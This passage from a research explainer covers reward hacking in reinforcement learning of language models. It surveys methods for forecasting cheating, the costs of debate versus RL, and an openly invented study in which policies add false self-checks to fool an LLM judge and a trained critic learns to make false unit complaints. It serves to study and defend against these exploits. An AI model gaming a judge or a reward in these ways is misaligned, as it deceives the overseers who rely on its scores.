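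A pilot run without reward hacking is only weak evidence that the full training run will avoid it. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, reports that RL produced less cheating than the group had expected, even on coding problems designed to allow it. The group suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry cheating over from one problem to another, and that OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models carry it over more readily. If possible, a team should therefore choose a pilot model from the same family as the one it plans to train.

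In another project, on leading indicators of reward hacking, EleutherAI looks for warning signs during training while cheating is still rare. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model to cheat, gave the openings of its reasoning to the original model, and counted how often the original went on to cheat. To estimate how often this would happen naturally, they weighted each case by how likely the original was to write that opening itself, relative to the copy. If the copy writes an opening 10,000 times as often as the original does, a cheat that follows it counts as 1/10,000 of a cheat.

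The method's estimates were far too low early in training. At the first checkpoint, it estimated a cheating rate of 3 in a billion, while the true rate was about 3 in 10,000. Most early cheats followed innocent reasoning, and the method did not look for cheats of that kind. The trend over the first few checkpoints was more useful. It perfectly separated the six cases in which cheating later became common from the ten in which it did not.

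That was an easy test, because eight of those ten cases came from models trained on unrelated material. The researchers also used supervised fine-tuning rather than RL to train models on examples of cheating, so it is unclear whether the trend would give a useful warning in a real training run.

The simulator in *SimHack* has predicted real RL much more accurately, though it needs some RL runs to start with. For each problem, it tracks the probability that the policy will solve it, cheat or do something else. It draws a simulated batch of answers, updates the probabilities with rules learned from real runs, and repeats. *SimHack* fitted these rules to ten runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used them to predict when a 4-billion-parameter model would start to cheat in most of its answers. The simulator's typical error was 11%, compared with 24% for an estimate from five real runs of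 the larger model.

They also used the simulator to choose a better order for the problems, which nearly doubled the time before cheating took over in real runs. The method works only for kinds of cheating that a detector can recognise and that already occur in the reference runs, so it is more useful for choosing training settings than for discovering new flaws.

### What the work costs

Studies without training are not always cheaper than studies with it. Arcadia Alignment paid about $500 per question for its largest sets of debates, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The group that trained Qwen debaters in July 2026 estimated that a 100-step RL run with a 30-billion-parameter open model costs about $250.

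| Work | Texts written by the debaters | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| One question with critiques and rebuttals (Sonnet 4.6) | 52,500 | $500 |
| One question with critiques only (Sonnet 4.6) | 2,550 | $24 |
| One 100-step RL run (Qwen) | 307,000 | $250 |
| Twelve such runs | 3.7 million | $3,000 |

The $24 estimate assumes the same price per text. Nearly all of the $500 pays for the 50,000 rebuttals. At $500 each, Arcadia Alignment's 28 questions would cost $14,000, as much as 56 of the Qwen runs.

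The cost comparison mainly reflects the choice of model, since a text from Sonnet cost about 12 times as much as one from Qwen. The July group expected RL to be about ten times as expensive with a larger or newer model. Each RL run also tests only one set of debate rules, while researchers can use one set of sampled debates to try many strengths of optimization at no extra cost.

Simple audits take much less compute than either. The one by Lyu and colleagues needed only 4,000 answers from the policy. A sensible plan would therefore start with an audit, then use best-of-N with critiques but few rebuttals, and then move to small RL runs instead of building deeper debate trees.

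### An invented study

The numbers in this example are invented. A team wants to train a small open model on physics problems, with a language model as the judge, and must decide whether to add a critic. The judge votes eight times on each solution, and the reward is the share of favourable votes.

The team chooses 200 problems and samples 64 solutions to each from the policy, 12,800 in all. Of these, 40% are right, and another 5% are wrong but end by falsely claiming that a second method gave the same result. For simplicity, suppose that every solution gets two, six or eight votes.

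| Kind of solution | Share of solutions | Eight votes | Six votes | Two votes | Average reward | Average reward with a critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 10% | 75% | 15% | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Wrong, ordinary mistake | 55% | 2% | 18% | 80% | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Wrong, with a false check | 5% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.85 | 0.43 |

If six or more votes count as acceptance, the judge is 79% accurate and accepts 25% of wrong solutions. If it accepted wrong solutions at random, it would pass about 160 of the 640 with a false check. It passes 512, so its errors are systematic. Without a critic, a solution with a false check also gets a higher reward than a correct one, so training should make false checks more common.

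The team then calculates the effect of keeping the highest-scoring of N solutions, treating all problems as alike and breaking ties at random.

| Solutions drawn (N) | Score, judge alone | Accuracy, judge alone | Score, with a critique | Accuracy, with a critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 40% | 0.46 | 40% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 61% | 0.72 | 70% |
| 16 | 0.95 | 51% | 0.88 | 77% |
| 64 | 1.00 | 44% | 0.98 | 76% |

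With the judge alone, accuracy soon starts to fall while the score keeps rising. Accuracy rises further with a critique and then holds nearly steady.

To see what a stronger critic might do, the team draws eight critiques for each of 1,600 solutions and keeps the most damaging. The judge then accepts 45% of correct solutions, down from 78%, and 5% of wrong ones, down from 14%. It still accepts correct solutions much more often than wrong ones, but a trained critic could push acceptance lower.

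The work so far has required about 331,000 texts, most of them single votes by the judge. At a tenth of a cent each, they cost about $330, more than a single RL run, which costs $250.

The team records three predictions for the pilot:

1. With the judge alone, more than 25% of solutions will contain a false check by step 100, and accuracy will be falling.
2. With a trained critic, false checks will stay below 10%.
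3. With a trained critic, the judge will still accept at least 30% of correct solutions.

The first prediction allows plenty of time for exploitation to start. With 256 solutions per step, about ten accepted false checks would appear in each step, and by Lyu and colleagues' rule, exploitation would start near step 27. But that rule comes from a different policy and different problems.

The pilot costs $1,500 and consists of six 100-step runs, three with the judge alone and three with a trained critic. With the judge alone, false checks pass 25% of solutions between steps 35 and 60, and accuracy climbs to 46% before falling to 33%. With a critic, false checks almost disappear and accuracy reaches 52%. Both predictions hold.

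The third fails. By the end of training, the judge accepts only 12% of correct solutions, because the critic has learned to claim that the units don't match. The prompted critic almost never made this claim, so choosing the best of eight critiques could not reveal how well the claim worked.

The team adds false complaints about units to the judge's audit, limits critiques to 100 words and spends another $750 on three new runs. If it had looked only at accuracy, it might have gone straight to a full training run with a critic that was close to winning every debate.

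### Tasks without ground truth

A research plan or a piece of advice may have no answer key to check the judge's verdicts against. In such cases, researchers often use a stronger judge that isn't used in training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, for example, used a smaller model to supply the reward and GPT-OSS-120B to score the trained policies.

Zhou's results show why this can be falsely reassuring. The 4-billion-parameter policy trained only on its own verdicts, but its wrong answers also became more convincing to judges not used in training. A 14-billion-parameter model from the same family accepted 57% of the wrong answers before the policy's training and 77% afterwards. A panel of judges from three families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training. Training against the panel instead did not solve the problem.

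A frontier model might have caught more of the errors than these fairly small judges did, but larger models may still miss the same kinds of errors as smaller ones. Yue and Vance cite evidence that models from different developers make increasingly similar mistakes, and that judges struggle to assess answers to questions they can't answer themselves.

A change in procedure helped much more than a change of judge. When Zhou made the judge commit to its own answer before using the policy's, its false-positive rate fell from 72% to 1%. A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. However, this judge could solve 93% of the problems the policy got wrong, and it could compare the two final answers exactly. Neither condition holds for a research plan beyond the judge's ability.

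On such tasks, a team probably also needs some careful human verdicts. It could ask experts to spend several hours on each of 100 outputs, including some from late in training, after the policy has had time to adapt. If the held-out judge approves 80% of the late outputs and the experts approve only 50%, a sample of 100 is large enough to show that the gap is not due to chance. The experts need that long because hurried evaluators, like those in Wen and colleagues' study, can be misled by the same outputs.
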